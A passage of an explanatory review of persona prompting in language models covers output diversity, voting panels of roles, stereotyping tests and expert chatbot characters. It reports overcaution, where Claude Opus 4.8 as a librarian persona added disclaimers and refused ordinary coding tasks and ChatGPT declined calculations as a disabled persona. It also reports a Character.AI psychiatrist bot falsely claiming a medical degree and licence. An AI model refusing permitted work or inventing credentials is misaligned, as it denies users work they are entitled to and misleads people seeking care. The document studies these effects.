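In the first four rows, greater distance between personas goes with more categories and slightly less useful ideas. The fifth row is an exception, because personas that a model had written for the task were as close together as random ones, yet they produced more categories than the evolved set, with a larger loss of usefulness. Moon and colleagues attribute the gains to the geometry of the persona set. Geometry may contribute, but the personas' content evidently matters too, and a good prompt without any persona also produced more variety than the evolved set.

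The distance among personas is fairly loosely correlated with the distance among answers. Across 14 ways of choosing personas, the correlation was 0.40 for unusual uses (90% interval −0.19 to 0.78) and 0.55 for a second task, a set of open-ended chat requests (0.12 to 0.81). Better evidence comes from six matched comparisons, which used the same pool and distance measure but replaced personas that represent the pool with personas far apart from one another. The answers became more spread out in all six, on both tasks.

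On the chat requests, average similarity between answers fell from 0.946 without personas to 0.864 with five random personas and 0.798 with the evolved ones. Random personas therefore achieved more than half of the reduction seen with evolved personas.

The effect on quality is less clear. For unusual uses, the judge's creativity score rose from 2.72 without a persona to 2.96 with random personas and 3.10 with evolved ones. The judge's usefulness ratings correlated at 0.60 with the average of two human raters, whose ratings correlated at 0.75 with each other, so the small loss in usefulness is probably real. On the chat requests, the judge's quality ratings correlated at only 0.16 with human ratings, so they can't establish that the more varied answers were as good as the others.

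### Longer personas and training data

Developers also use personas to produce synthetic training data. They ask a model to write the requests that thousands of invented people might make, or to answer a request as each of those people, hoping that varied personas will lead to varied text. PersonaHub was built for this purpose, and its persona descriptions are more detailed than a job title.

*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested whether more detailed personas make a model's writing more varied. The study cut each of 100 PersonaHub descriptions to its first clause, so "A PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". Two models answered 100 creative-writing requests with every long and every short persona. The table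 gives compression ratios, where lower means more varied wording. The ratio for human answers to the same requests was 2.51.

| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Short persona | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Long persona | 2.71 | 2.27 |
| No persona, with a word limit | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Short persona, with a word limit | 2.51 | 2.24 |
| Long persona, with a word limit | 2.51 | 2.20 |

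The longer description made no difference for Llama and very little for DeepSeek. A word limit based on the length of the human answer increased variety more than either persona did for Llama, and about as much as a short persona did for DeepSeek. A separate score for similarity in meaning barely changed with any persona, so the small gains seem to be in vocabulary and phrasing. DeepSeek's answers with long and short personas were more alike when the request was long, presumably because a detailed request leaves less for a persona to influence.

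Kambhatla and colleagues also found that requests written from PersonaHub personas were less varied than requests written by people, with higher compression ratios (2.84 and 3.20, against 2.58 and 2.47). The comparison didn't include requests that a model wrote without personas, which might have been even more repetitive, so it doesn't show that the personas reduced variety. Even the long personas were only about a sentence, so the results don't show whether a profile of several pages would add more variety.

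### Variety and reference match

Themes that differ from those of human experts lower a model's reference match but may raise its variety. Suppose ten experts' themes serve as the reference for the footbridge interviews. A researcher runs the model four times without a role and four times with different roles, then merges the duplicates in each set. Blind raters check the themes from the role runs that are missing from the experts' list. The numbers here are invented.

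| | Four runs without a role | Four roles |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct themes | 8 | 14 |
| Themes on the experts' list | 7 | 8 |
| Coverage of the list | 7/10 = 70% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Share of themes on the list | 7/8 = 88% | 8/14 = 57% |
| Other themes that raters accept | Not rated | 3 of 6 |
| Share of themes judged valid | Not rated | 11/14 = 79% |

Adding the roles yields one more of the experts' themes, but the share of themes found that are on the experts' list falls from 88% to 57%. Taken alone, that fall overstates the harm to the analysis, and the near doubling in the number of themes overstates the gain in range. The raters judged that three of the themes not on the list were sound ones that the experts had missed, and that the interviews didn't support the other three.

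The match would be 57% whether the raters had accepted all six extra themes or none of them, but the share of valid themes would be 100% in the first case and 57% in the second. A low match can therefore reflect either useful variety or mistakes. The extra themes from Auto-TA's roles were not checked, so they could be either. In an extreme case, the nonsense persona increased the distance between answers, but a third of those answers were invalid.

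When correct answers are known, a loss of variety among them can be separated from a loss of variety among mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues did this by measuring variety among all of a model's answers and again among only the correct ones. On a set of short programming problems, 38% of the variety lost in training was among correct programs, and the rest came from making fewer different mistakes. On a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the loss was among correct answers. Even without mistakes, more variety isn't always better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary more than the data they are supposed to match.

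In the footbridge example, a fair comparison would also have the raters check the one unlisted theme from the runs without a role. If they accepted it, those runs would have 8 valid themes and no bad ones, against 11 valid and 3 bad ones from the runs with roles. An analyst who reads every theme can discard the bad ones and may find the three extra valid ones useful. The bad ones do more harm if a system pools the answers into a decision without anyone reviewing them first.

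## Experiments with panels of roles

Some systems combine the answers of several roles into one decision. Calling a model repeatedly without roles often raises accuracy too, so a fair test compares the panel with an equal number of runs without roles, as in tests of variety. In recent comparisons, giving one model different roles raised accuracy by about a point at most, and using different underlying models raised it more.

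### From separate answers to one decision

A panel for the footbridge might work like this:

1. A developer, or the model itself, chooses the roles, such as an engineer, an insurance lawyer and a head of winter maintenance.
2. Each agent answers the question alone. Loweimi and colleagues advise sending separate requests, because in a single request each role sees the answers before it.
3. In some systems, the agents then read one another's answers and revise their own, for one or more rounds.
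4. The system combines the answers. It can take a majority vote, have the agents rank the candidate answers, or ask a model to write a synthesis.

The best way for a panel to choose its final answer seems to depend on the task. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), consensus methods did better on knowledge tasks, by 2.8%, and voting did better on reasoning tasks, by 13.2%.

A panel differs from a single answer in several ways at once. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Consilium* that a rigorous test of panels in medicine should try to separate the effects of extra answers, different roles, the method of combining answers, and discussion.

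### When a vote helps

Suppose five agents each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. The gain from a majority vote depends on whether the agents make their mistakes on the same questions.

| How the mistakes fall | One agent | Vote of five | Vote of a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 70% | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| All agents fail on the same 20% of questions, and independently on the rest | 70% | 79% | 80% |
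| Always on the same questions | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the middle row, all the agents get the same 20% of questions wrong, and each agent is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Voting removes nearly all the mistakes on the rest, but adding more votes can't fix the mistakes that all the agents share.

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives a formula for how many independent votes a panel is worth:

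effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the middle row, ρ is about 0.58, so the five votes are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves that while ρ stays above zero, adding agents doesn't guarantee that the vote will keep getting more reliable.

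Five roles on one model are likely to resemble the middle row, or even the last. If the model learned something false about frost damage, the engineer, the lawyer and the maintenance head may all repeat it. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three GPT-5.5 agents (a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert) decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Their errors were strongly correlated, especially between the advocate and the domain expert. Rewriting the role prompts helped little, and 49 of 120 test items came out wrong under every version.

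Different models also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### The first expert panels

The best result for roles comes from *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (Do, Duong and colleagues, 2024). Its method extends ExpertPrompting (2023), which writes a description of an ideal expert for each request. The model names three experts and answers once as each. It then lists the points that most of them share, resolves their conflicts, adds points that only one of them made, and writes a combined answer. Finally, it picks the best of the combined and individual answers.

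Do and colleagues also applied the same combining procedure to answers from other sources. The table shows the percentage of true answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Answers that the model combined | ChatGPT | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No roles, one temperature | 78.38 | 80.19 |
| No roles, several temperatures | 72.21 | 81.68 |
| One expert role, repeated | 80.54 | 79.32 |
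| Different expert roles | 89.35 | 87.15 |

The other rows also had extra answers and the combining procedure, so these can't explain a lead of 5 to 9 points over the best alternative. The roles may have worked partly as hints, though. In one example, about a superstition, a "superstition expert" and a "folklore historian" both answered that it brings bad luck, while an "animal behaviorist" said it has no real effect. Naming a scientist who studies animals already points towards the true answer. ChatGPT's score fell with more experts, to 85.92% with five and 84.82% with ten. The models are old, and the grader was a version of ChatGPT.

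Experiments with medical panels have weaker controls. *MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) had a model choose medical specialties for each exam question, usually five for the question and two for the answer options. An agent for each specialty wrote an analysis, another agent summarised the analyses in a report, and the specialists requested changes until all approved it or five rounds had passed. With GPT-4, the panel averaged 86.7% on nine tests, compared with 83.0% for a vote of five plain answers and 85.4% for the same vote when the prompts included worked examples. The panel also used more model calls, since the seven specialists' analyses alone outnumber the five plain answers.

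The choice of specialists did seem to matter. Accuracy on MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions, fell from 63.8% to 60.5% without the most relevant specialist but rose to 66.2% without the least relevant one, so including a marginally relevant specialist can lower accuracy.

To avoid unnecessary panels, *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) has a moderator agent judge how complex a question is and send it to one doctor agent, a team or a series of teams. This system scored 88.7% on MedQA, against 83.9% for repeated answers from one agent. In the same experiment, MedAgents scored 79.1%, lower than repetition, and needed 20.3 calls per question, compared with 9.3 for MDAgents and 6.0 for repetition. These rankings are uncertain because each test had only 50 questions, so one question is worth two percentage points.

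Much of the benefit in such systems comes from information and review. Adding moderator feedback and a search of medical texts raised the average accuracy of MDAgents from 71.8% to 80.3%. In a later medical system, *EMR* (2026), removing the planner and department agents lowered accuracy by 2.9%, while removing stored lessons from earlier cases lowered it by 6.7%. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested adding a recruited specialist when relevant medical evidence was already supplied. The specialist raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 36.0% to 37.0% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 26.3% to 23.9%.

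### Roles, repetition and different models

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) separated these factors while matching the number of calls in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They built panels of 2 to 16 agents from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and ran them on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. The roles were short lines such as "You are an expert mathematician". *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (2026) reports a smaller comparison on 500 questions about images, with a proponent, an opponent and a mediator as the roles. The table shows accuracy in percent, using the best panel size for each of Yang and colleagues' conditions.

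| | One model, no roles | One model, different roles | Different models, no roles | Different models and roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, vote | 65.5 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 76.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, debate | 65.5 | 66.1 | 71.3 | 77.4 |
| *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking*, three single models | 63.6, 66.6, 68.8 | 64.8, 68.0, 70.2 | 72.4 | Not tested |

Giving one model different roles added between 0.5 and 1.4 points over simply repeating the model without roles. Using different models added about 6 points in the first study. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because Yang and colleagues averaged the single-model results over all three models, and a mixed panel can beat that average without beating the best of the three. In the image study, the mixed pool did beat the best single model, but it scored only 2.2 points higher than the role-playing version of that model,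 which also followed a different procedure.

In the last column, roles added 5 to 6 points when the models already differed. It's unclear why they helped so much more there than on one model. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) also added roles to agents that already differed in model and behaviour, and found only a small improvement. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents drew their personas from a set of 20, and neither the particular personas nor their diversity had a detectable effect on performance.

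Yang and colleagues also found that roles can make answers more varied without making the vote much more accurate. They used embeddings to estimate how many distinct lines of reasoning the agents' answers contained. On ARC, a set of school science questions, roles raised this number from 1.20 to 1.35 but accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.5%. Using different models raised the number only to 1.25 but accuracy to 83.8%.

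Instead of professions, Nitarach assigned problem-solving strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. Voting among eight attempts with the same prompt solved an average of 39.3 out of 50 olympiad-level maths problems. An even mix of four strategies solved 38, and two lighter mixes solved 40, all within the range of the 21 baseline runs. Nitarach explains this by saying that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated, but the evidence is an artefact of the formula used, which estimates the correlation within a single problem. If some of the N attempts are right and others wrong, the formula always gives −1/(N − 1), which is −0.143 for eight attempts, however independent they are.

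Plain repetition also helps less than it used to. According to *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025), newer models give nearly identical answers to problems they can already solve, so extra runs are worthwhile only on hard ones. The same is presumably true of panels of roles.

### Discussion and minority views

Discussion also adds computation, and it may not improve on a vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran five copies of one model on seven tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single answer averaged 72.1%, a vote 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. The vote's lead over debate came entirely from an arithmetic test, where it scored 99% to debate's 76%. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vote still led by about two points with arithmetic excluded. Longer debates mostly did worse, and Qwen's average fell to 70.5% after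 five rounds.

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent shifts its belief towards the answers it reads, in proportion to how many agents gave each one. The group therefore tends to strengthen its initial majority, whether that majority is right or wrong. On average, an agent's belief in the correct answer does not change.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found a modest benefit from interaction. They gave Llama 3.1 70B up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Accuracy rose from 64.3% for a single answer to 68.7% for a vote among repeated answers, 70.0% for debate, and 71.4% for a method in which some copies propose answers and later copies merge them. Repetition accounts for 4.4 of the 7.1 percentage points in the largest gain. Roles explain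 none of the differences, because every agent had the same role of reasoning expert.

The order in which agents speak can affect their verdicts when they see one another's answers. In Ji's panel, the first speaker tended to pull the others towards the verdict its role favoured. On scientific claims, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order. The second round mostly repeated points from the first. Seeing earlier arguments can also help. On one test of Wikipedia claims, agents that could read the full discussion scored 83.6%, compared with 78.8% for agents that couldn't.

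A correct minority answer can be lost in discussion or in a vote. Bokov and colleagues cite earlier work in which pressure to agree suppressed correct minority positions. In their own test on 190 difficult medical cases, an LLM judge scored the panel's final report above the main specialist's opinion on all five qualities it compared. But the report drew on several opinions and rounds of review, so extra computation could explain the improvement. On Nitarach's maths problems, 20 attempts included at least one correct answer for about 45 of the 50 problems, but a vote of eight solved only 39.3 on average.

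A synthesis can keep a point that only one agent made. When Do and colleagues skipped the step that collects such points, ChatGPT's score on TruthfulQA fell from 89.35% to 86.90%. Loweimi and colleagues suggest leaving the final choice to the user. A moderator would return the sharpest disagreements to the roles for one round of replies, then report where they still differ and why. The council would then learn that only the head of winter maintenance wanted to close the footbridge, and could check the reasons before deciding. Loweimi and colleagues did not test this advice, but it avoids turning several opinions from one model into a verdict that looks unanimous.

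## Tests for stereotyping and irrelevant detail

A role prompt often gives little more than a job title, so the model fills in the rest of the person from its training. Some of these additions may be useful, such as an engineer's habit of asking how long a crack has been there. Others may be stereotypes, such as the idea that a librarian can't program. Adding more roles doesn't solve this, because each new role can bring stereotypes as well as expertise.

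To detect such assumptions, researchers keep the task fixed, change one detail of the persona that shouldn't matter, and compare the answers. If a model solves fewer chemistry problems as "a religious person" than as "a human", the persona caused the drop, because the correct answers are the same for everyone. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used this method to show that names and favourite colours could lower accuracy. Opinions are harder to test because groups of people do differ in them. A model that gave every persona the same answer could also be wrong, so researchers need to compare its answers with those of real members of the group.

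Test results can also depend on how the prompt conveys the detail. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with six ways of signalling a user's demographic group, including names and explicit statements. The choice of signal could change the conclusion about bias, so a result from one signal may not hold for another.

### Demographic groups and reasoning

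*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), an early large test, found severe effects. It tested four models with 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or political affiliation. The models answered questions from 24 datasets on subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and programming, where none of these traits is a good reason for a lower score. With the baseline persona, "a human", they scored about as well as with no persona.

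With the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, the "physically disabled person" and "religious person" personas scored on average at least 35% below the baseline. These drops are relative, so a fall from 60% to 39% correct would count as 35%. The religious persona's score on college chemistry fell by 69%. Overall, 80% of the personas did significantly worse on at least one dataset, but with 24 datasets a single bad result could be chance. The disability result is much harder to dismiss as chance, because the disabled persona's score differed significantly from the able-bodied persona's on 23 of the 24 datasets.

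When asked directly, the model denied that disability affects mathematical ability. In the role of a disabled person, however, it often declined to calculate because of the disability, and such refusals made up 58% of that persona's errors. Refusals are easy to notice, but some gaps remained when Gupta and colleagues compared personas only on questions that the model had answered in both roles. On college mathematics, the Trump supporter persona still scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter persona.

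The prompts encouraged some of this. One of the three persona instructions told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities" of the persona, the same wording that encouraged refusals in Kang and colleagues' test of an artist persona. Results varied with the instruction, and with one of the three, the disabled persona's average drop grew from 40% to 53%.

GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the study, showed a significant drop in accuracy for 42% of the personas. Later results suggest that this effect has shrunk further. In *From Single to Societal* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on GPQA, the doctoral-level science test, varied by only 2.2 points across gender personas. Its trustworthiness scores, from experiments in which agents tried to persuade one another, varied by 10.8 points. A persona that barely affects exam answers may therefore still affect how agents treat one another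 in a panel.

*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B a questionnaire about beliefs on gender and sex, and found almost no difference between personas. The models could be stereotyping less, or only responding less to personas. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Its models largely kept the same reasoning whatever the persona, and still matched some groups' judgements better than others'. All these studies concern demographic groups, and the accuracy result comes from an old model.

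### A librarian asked to program

A profession can produce a similar refusal in a much newer model. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 12 programming tasks, each with its own automatic tests. The models worked under four system prompts, one without a persona and three with biographies several paragraphs long. Maya is an engineer who likes well-structured code, Ron is an engineer who likes short code, and Linnea is a research librarian. Linnea's biography doesn't mention programming or tell the model to decline anything. Five runs of each combination produced 480 answers.

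| Persona | Opus 4.8, tests passed | Opus 4.8, change in length | GPT-5.5, tests passed | GPT-5.5, change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | n/a | 97% | n/a |
| Maya, thorough engineer | 87% | +16% | 96% | −3% |
| Ron, minimalist engineer | 90% | −30% | 96% | −25% |
| Linnea, librarian | 67% | −20% | 95% | −9% |

As Linnea, Opus added a disclaimer to 55 of its 60 answers, usually that it was a librarian and not a software developer. Twelve answers contained no code. In one of those, it offered to find the user three books and a database tutorial instead. GPT-5.5 included code and added no disclaimer in all 59 of its complete answers as Linnea.

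An answer without code scored zero, so the 12 refusals alone account for about three quarters of Opus's drop. The other 48 answers passed about 84% of the tests, closer to the baseline but still below it. Opus seems to have inferred that a librarian doesn't program, although some librarians do. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused science questions outside its assigned field in Basil and colleagues' tests.

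The engineer personas are weaker evidence that models infer behaviour from an identity. Ron's biography says his code is usually shorter than his teammates', which a model could treat as an instruction. Neither engineer raised the pass rate, but both models started so close to 100% that an improvement would have been hard to detect.

Salomon and colleagues registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, but decided to count disclaimers and refusals only after noticing them. The difference in pass rates between the two models was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that accounted for having only 12 tasks. The evidence on disclaimers is stronger, because they appeared in most of Opus's answers to every task. The study tested only a librarian persona on two models, so it doesn't show how either model would behave as an accountant or a nurse.

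### Predicting an effect on another model or wording

If Opus refuses to program as a librarian, someone who uses another model would like to know whether to expect the same. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied this more generally. They used 57 attributes, covering demographics, values, work, health and daily habits. The models chose between two answers, A and B, and the researchers calculated how strongly each persona p favoured A:

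z(p) = log P(A | p) − log P(B | p)

The effect of an attribute is the change in z when only that attribute changes. If a model gives A a probability of 80% when its persona is cautious and 50% when its persona is bold, the effect is log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.5/0.5), or about 1.39.

The study covered seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair being a pretrained model and the same model after further training. The simplest way to predict the trained model's effects is to multiply all the pretrained model's effects by one number. A more detailed rule uses a separate multiplier for every attribute and type of question. Zhou and colleagues fitted both rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. The detailed rule did better in six pairs, but the gains were modest, and only those for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 held up in the strictest analysis.

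The paper then used the detailed multipliers from one pair to predict another, adjusting only their overall strength. This worked worse than using one number for everything in 40 of 42 combinations. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but gave no significant benefit. The paper describes such effects as predictable but not transferable from one pair to another.

The researchers also predicted one trained model's effects directly from another's. The median score was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming no effect. Predictions from the model's own pretrained version scored between 0.62 and 0.79. A result from another model is therefore somewhat informative, but a poor substitute for testing the model in use.

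Rewording the prompt caused similar problems. In all six pairs tested, multipliers fitted to the new wording predicted better than the old multipliers did, even with their strength adjusted. Changing only the examples in the prompt did less harm. In the pretrained models, a single trait had only 2% to 10% as much effect inside a full profile as it had alone. A detail that changes answers in a one-line prompt may therefore do much less in a profile of several pages.

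A strong response to a persona also doesn't show that the response is accurate. In a separate comparison with American survey data, the models got the direction of a difference between groups right only 57% to 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Two random halves of the human respondents agreed 95% of the time. These results come from small models and forced choices, and few of the attributes resemble a professional role, so the results are only indirect evidence about surgeon or engineer personas.

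### Caricature and flattening

In a caricature, the persona's typical traits displace the subject. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 wrote forum comments about computers and electronics. It wrote about the topic when its persona was "a person", but mainly about identity when its persona was "a nonbinary person".

Their definition has two parts. The answer must be distinguishable from one written without a persona, and it must exaggerate what sets the persona apart. To measure exaggeration, they collected answers that had a topic but no persona, and answers that had a persona but no topic. They used the typical words of each set to define a direction in an embedding space that runs from the topic to the persona. If s is an answer's average similarity to that direction,

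exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

where s_topic and s_persona are the averages for the two comparison sets. A score of 0 means that the answer resembles an ordinary comment on the topic, and a score of 1 means that it resembles a general self-description by the persona.

In the forum test, scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific questions. But a low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The "woman" persona had one of the lowest scores, yet when given no topic, it wrote enthusiastically about a new vacuum cleaner.

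Flattening means that a model's answers for a group differ too little from one another. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups in the United States. They collected 100 free-text answers to each question from each group and model. The human answers were more varied in nearly every comparison. When the researchers sorted the answers onto a five-point scale, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall on only three of the points. Wang and colleagues attribute the models' lack of variety to training that rewards the most likely text.

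They also asked people to answer as members of groups they didn't belong to. For some groups, the models' answers were closer to these imitations than to what the group's own members wrote. For instance, when GPT-4 answered as a person with impaired vision, it began its view on immigration by saying that it could not fully see the crowds at the border. The models may have learned to write this way because text that mentions a group often comes from outsiders.

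The models in these two studies are old, but later studies have found both problems. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found that all eight models it tested tended to give similar answers for people with different profiles. Detailed information about a real person doesn't necessarily help. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models given such information produced answers that correlated with the person's own at only 0.20 on average. Kassis's judges likewise recognised a named expert about as easily from a model's stereotype as from a sourced file.

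### Stereotyped professions

Cheng's and Wang's studies didn't test professions, but the ideas of caricature and flattening apply to them too. Suppose a patient asks whether a painful knee needs an operation. A caricatured surgeon would write about incisions, implants and complications, and might leave out physiotherapy, waiting a few months, or whether the patient has anyone at home to help. A flattened surgeon would give the same advice in every run, even if real surgeons would disagree about the case. The emergency roles in *The Persona Paradox*, which raised accuracy on emergencies but often lowered it on routine cases, may be a real example of professional caricature.

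*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) compared three recent models with human therapists and found that the models tended towards the stereotype of a psychologist who mostly asks questions. The study sorted each therapist's turn into ten kinds of "move", such as asking for information, challenging a belief, explaining how a problem works or practising a skill. Given the start of a real session, each model wrote the therapist's next turn. The models asked for information far more than the therapists did and neglected techniques common in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a widely used treatment. An anxious client might therefore get another question about the panic and never hear that avoiding a situation can keep the fear going.

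The therapist role may not cause the questions, which Baldo and colleagues suggest come from the models' general training as assistants. They don't judge which style is better. The evidence on technique also conflicts. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) cites a comparison in which models followed CBT guidelines more closely than human peer counsellors but showed less empathy and cultural understanding.

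Flattening within a profession is clearest among doctors. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians and 12 models chose an action for each of 50 cases. Pairs of physicians agreed on 38% to 82% of the cases, and pairs of models on 60% to 92%. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) also found much less variation in models' ratings than in physicians'. Neither comparison isolates the effect of giving a model a role. Some of the doctors' disagreement may also be error, which models shouldn't copy.

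More varied answers don't necessarily match real experts' answers better, though. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models answered a security survey using personas based on six human experts. The models disagreed widely, as the experts did, but their answers rarely matched those of the experts they were supposed to represent.

Giving a model a job title can also change its answers to questions that have nothing to do with the job. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five open models ten questions from international values surveys, using 234 occupations as personas. Therapist and designer personas placed more weight on self-expression, auditor and security analyst personas gave more secular answers, and clergy personas gave more traditional ones. Without answers from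 real auditors or therapists, the study can't show which of these differences are stereotypes.

A model that writes its own expert descriptions may also add demographic assumptions. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models invent more than 1.5 million workers in 41 occupations and compared them with American labour statistics. GPT-4 gave more than 90% of workers the same gender in 31 of the occupations. The errors didn't always follow the usual stereotype. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini 2.5 made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. An automatically written expert persona may likewise include a name or background that is irrelevant to the task but still affects the answer.

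### Remedies for demographic stereotypes

Gupta and colleagues tried instructing ChatGPT-3.5 not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, and to assume the persona was as competent as any human. None of these instructions helped much. Adding relevant expertise to the persona, as in "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, reduced the gap considerably. But this works only when someone knows the subject in advance, and a general instruction to assume expertise in the subject worked less well.

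Cheng and colleagues recommend asking specific questions when simulating opinions, because these produced less caricature than broad topics. Wang and colleagues found that a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of real Black participants than the label "Black man" did, though the answers still differed. Raising the temperature didn't solve flattening, because GPT-4's text became incoherent before its answers were as varied as people's. Wang and colleagues also found that random personas with no demographic label usually did at least as well as demographic ones when the aim was only to cover more ideas. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) reports that a persona's other instructions can also drive polarisation in simulated social networks, so removing labels may not be enough there.

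It's unclear whether a fuller description helps. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that more detailed and realistic profiles brought the spread of personality scores closer to that of real people. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that richer descriptions made personas behave more alike, and that age and gender alone predicted behaviour better than detailed customer profiles. Both results can be true, because a simulated population can have a realistic spread even if individual personas poorly match the people they describe.

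### Remedies for professional stereotypes

For professions, the most promising remedy is to make the model choose from a list of things a professional might do. Baldo and colleagues turned their ten therapeutic moves into tools and had the models call one before each reply. This roughly halved the difference between the models' mix of moves and the therapists', and raised agreement with the therapist's actual next move by 7 to 9 percentage points. Putting the same list in the system prompt had little effect, so describing what a psychologist does may not be enough. The experiment did not measure whether clients would benefit.

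The same approach might help the caricatured surgeon, who could be told to consider non-surgical treatment before recommending an operation. None of these studies tested that, or the simplest fix for Linnea, which would be adding a sentence to her biography saying that she writes code when asked. Until someone does, the practical safeguard is to run a sample of real requests with and without the role, using the model and wording that will be deployed, and to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

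## Expert characters in deployed products

An expert role can change who users believe is advising them, even when it barely changes the model's answers. Someone may follow bad advice because it seems to come from a psychiatrist, or tell a chatbot things they would normally tell only a therapist. These risks depend largely on how the product presents the role. The first example below is invented, and the others come from real disputes.

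| How the role appears | Example | What a user could wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden from the user | A system prompt contains "You are an experienced cardiologist" | Nothing, unless the model mentions its role |
| Visible professional label | A character's description is "Doctor of psychiatry" | A trained professional is answering |
| Claim to hold a licence | The character gives a licence number | A regulator has checked the adviser's qualifications |
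| Real person's name | A comment on a draft appears next to a journalist's name | The journalist wrote or approved the comment |

Most experiments on expert personas use hidden instructions, but a model can reveal a hidden role on its own, as Claude Opus 4.8 usually did with its librarian persona. A hidden instruction to be a doctor could likewise lead a model to tell users that it is one.

### Doctors and therapists on Character.AI

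Some of the most detailed allegations concern Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for other people to chat with. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania asked a state court to stop the company from practising medicine without a licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He picked one called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

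The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration in the UK. He then asked about Pennsylvania, and it claimed a licence there too, giving a number that the state says is not a valid medical licence.

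The model may have claimed the false licence without anyone writing it into the character. If role-play works as Shanahan and colleagues describe, the model answers as a psychiatrist plausibly would. This makes the role convincing, but it can also produce false credentials, because most psychiatrists would say yes if a patient asked whether they were licensed.

A platform can reply that it tells users its characters are fictional. This defence is partly convincing, since "You are her patient" reads like the opening of a game, and many users presumably treat it as one. It is weaker once a user describes real symptoms and asks directly about the character's qualifications. If the character insists that its licence is real despite a notice on the page that everything is fictional, the user has to decide which to believe, and someone who came for help with depression may not be in a good position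 to do that.

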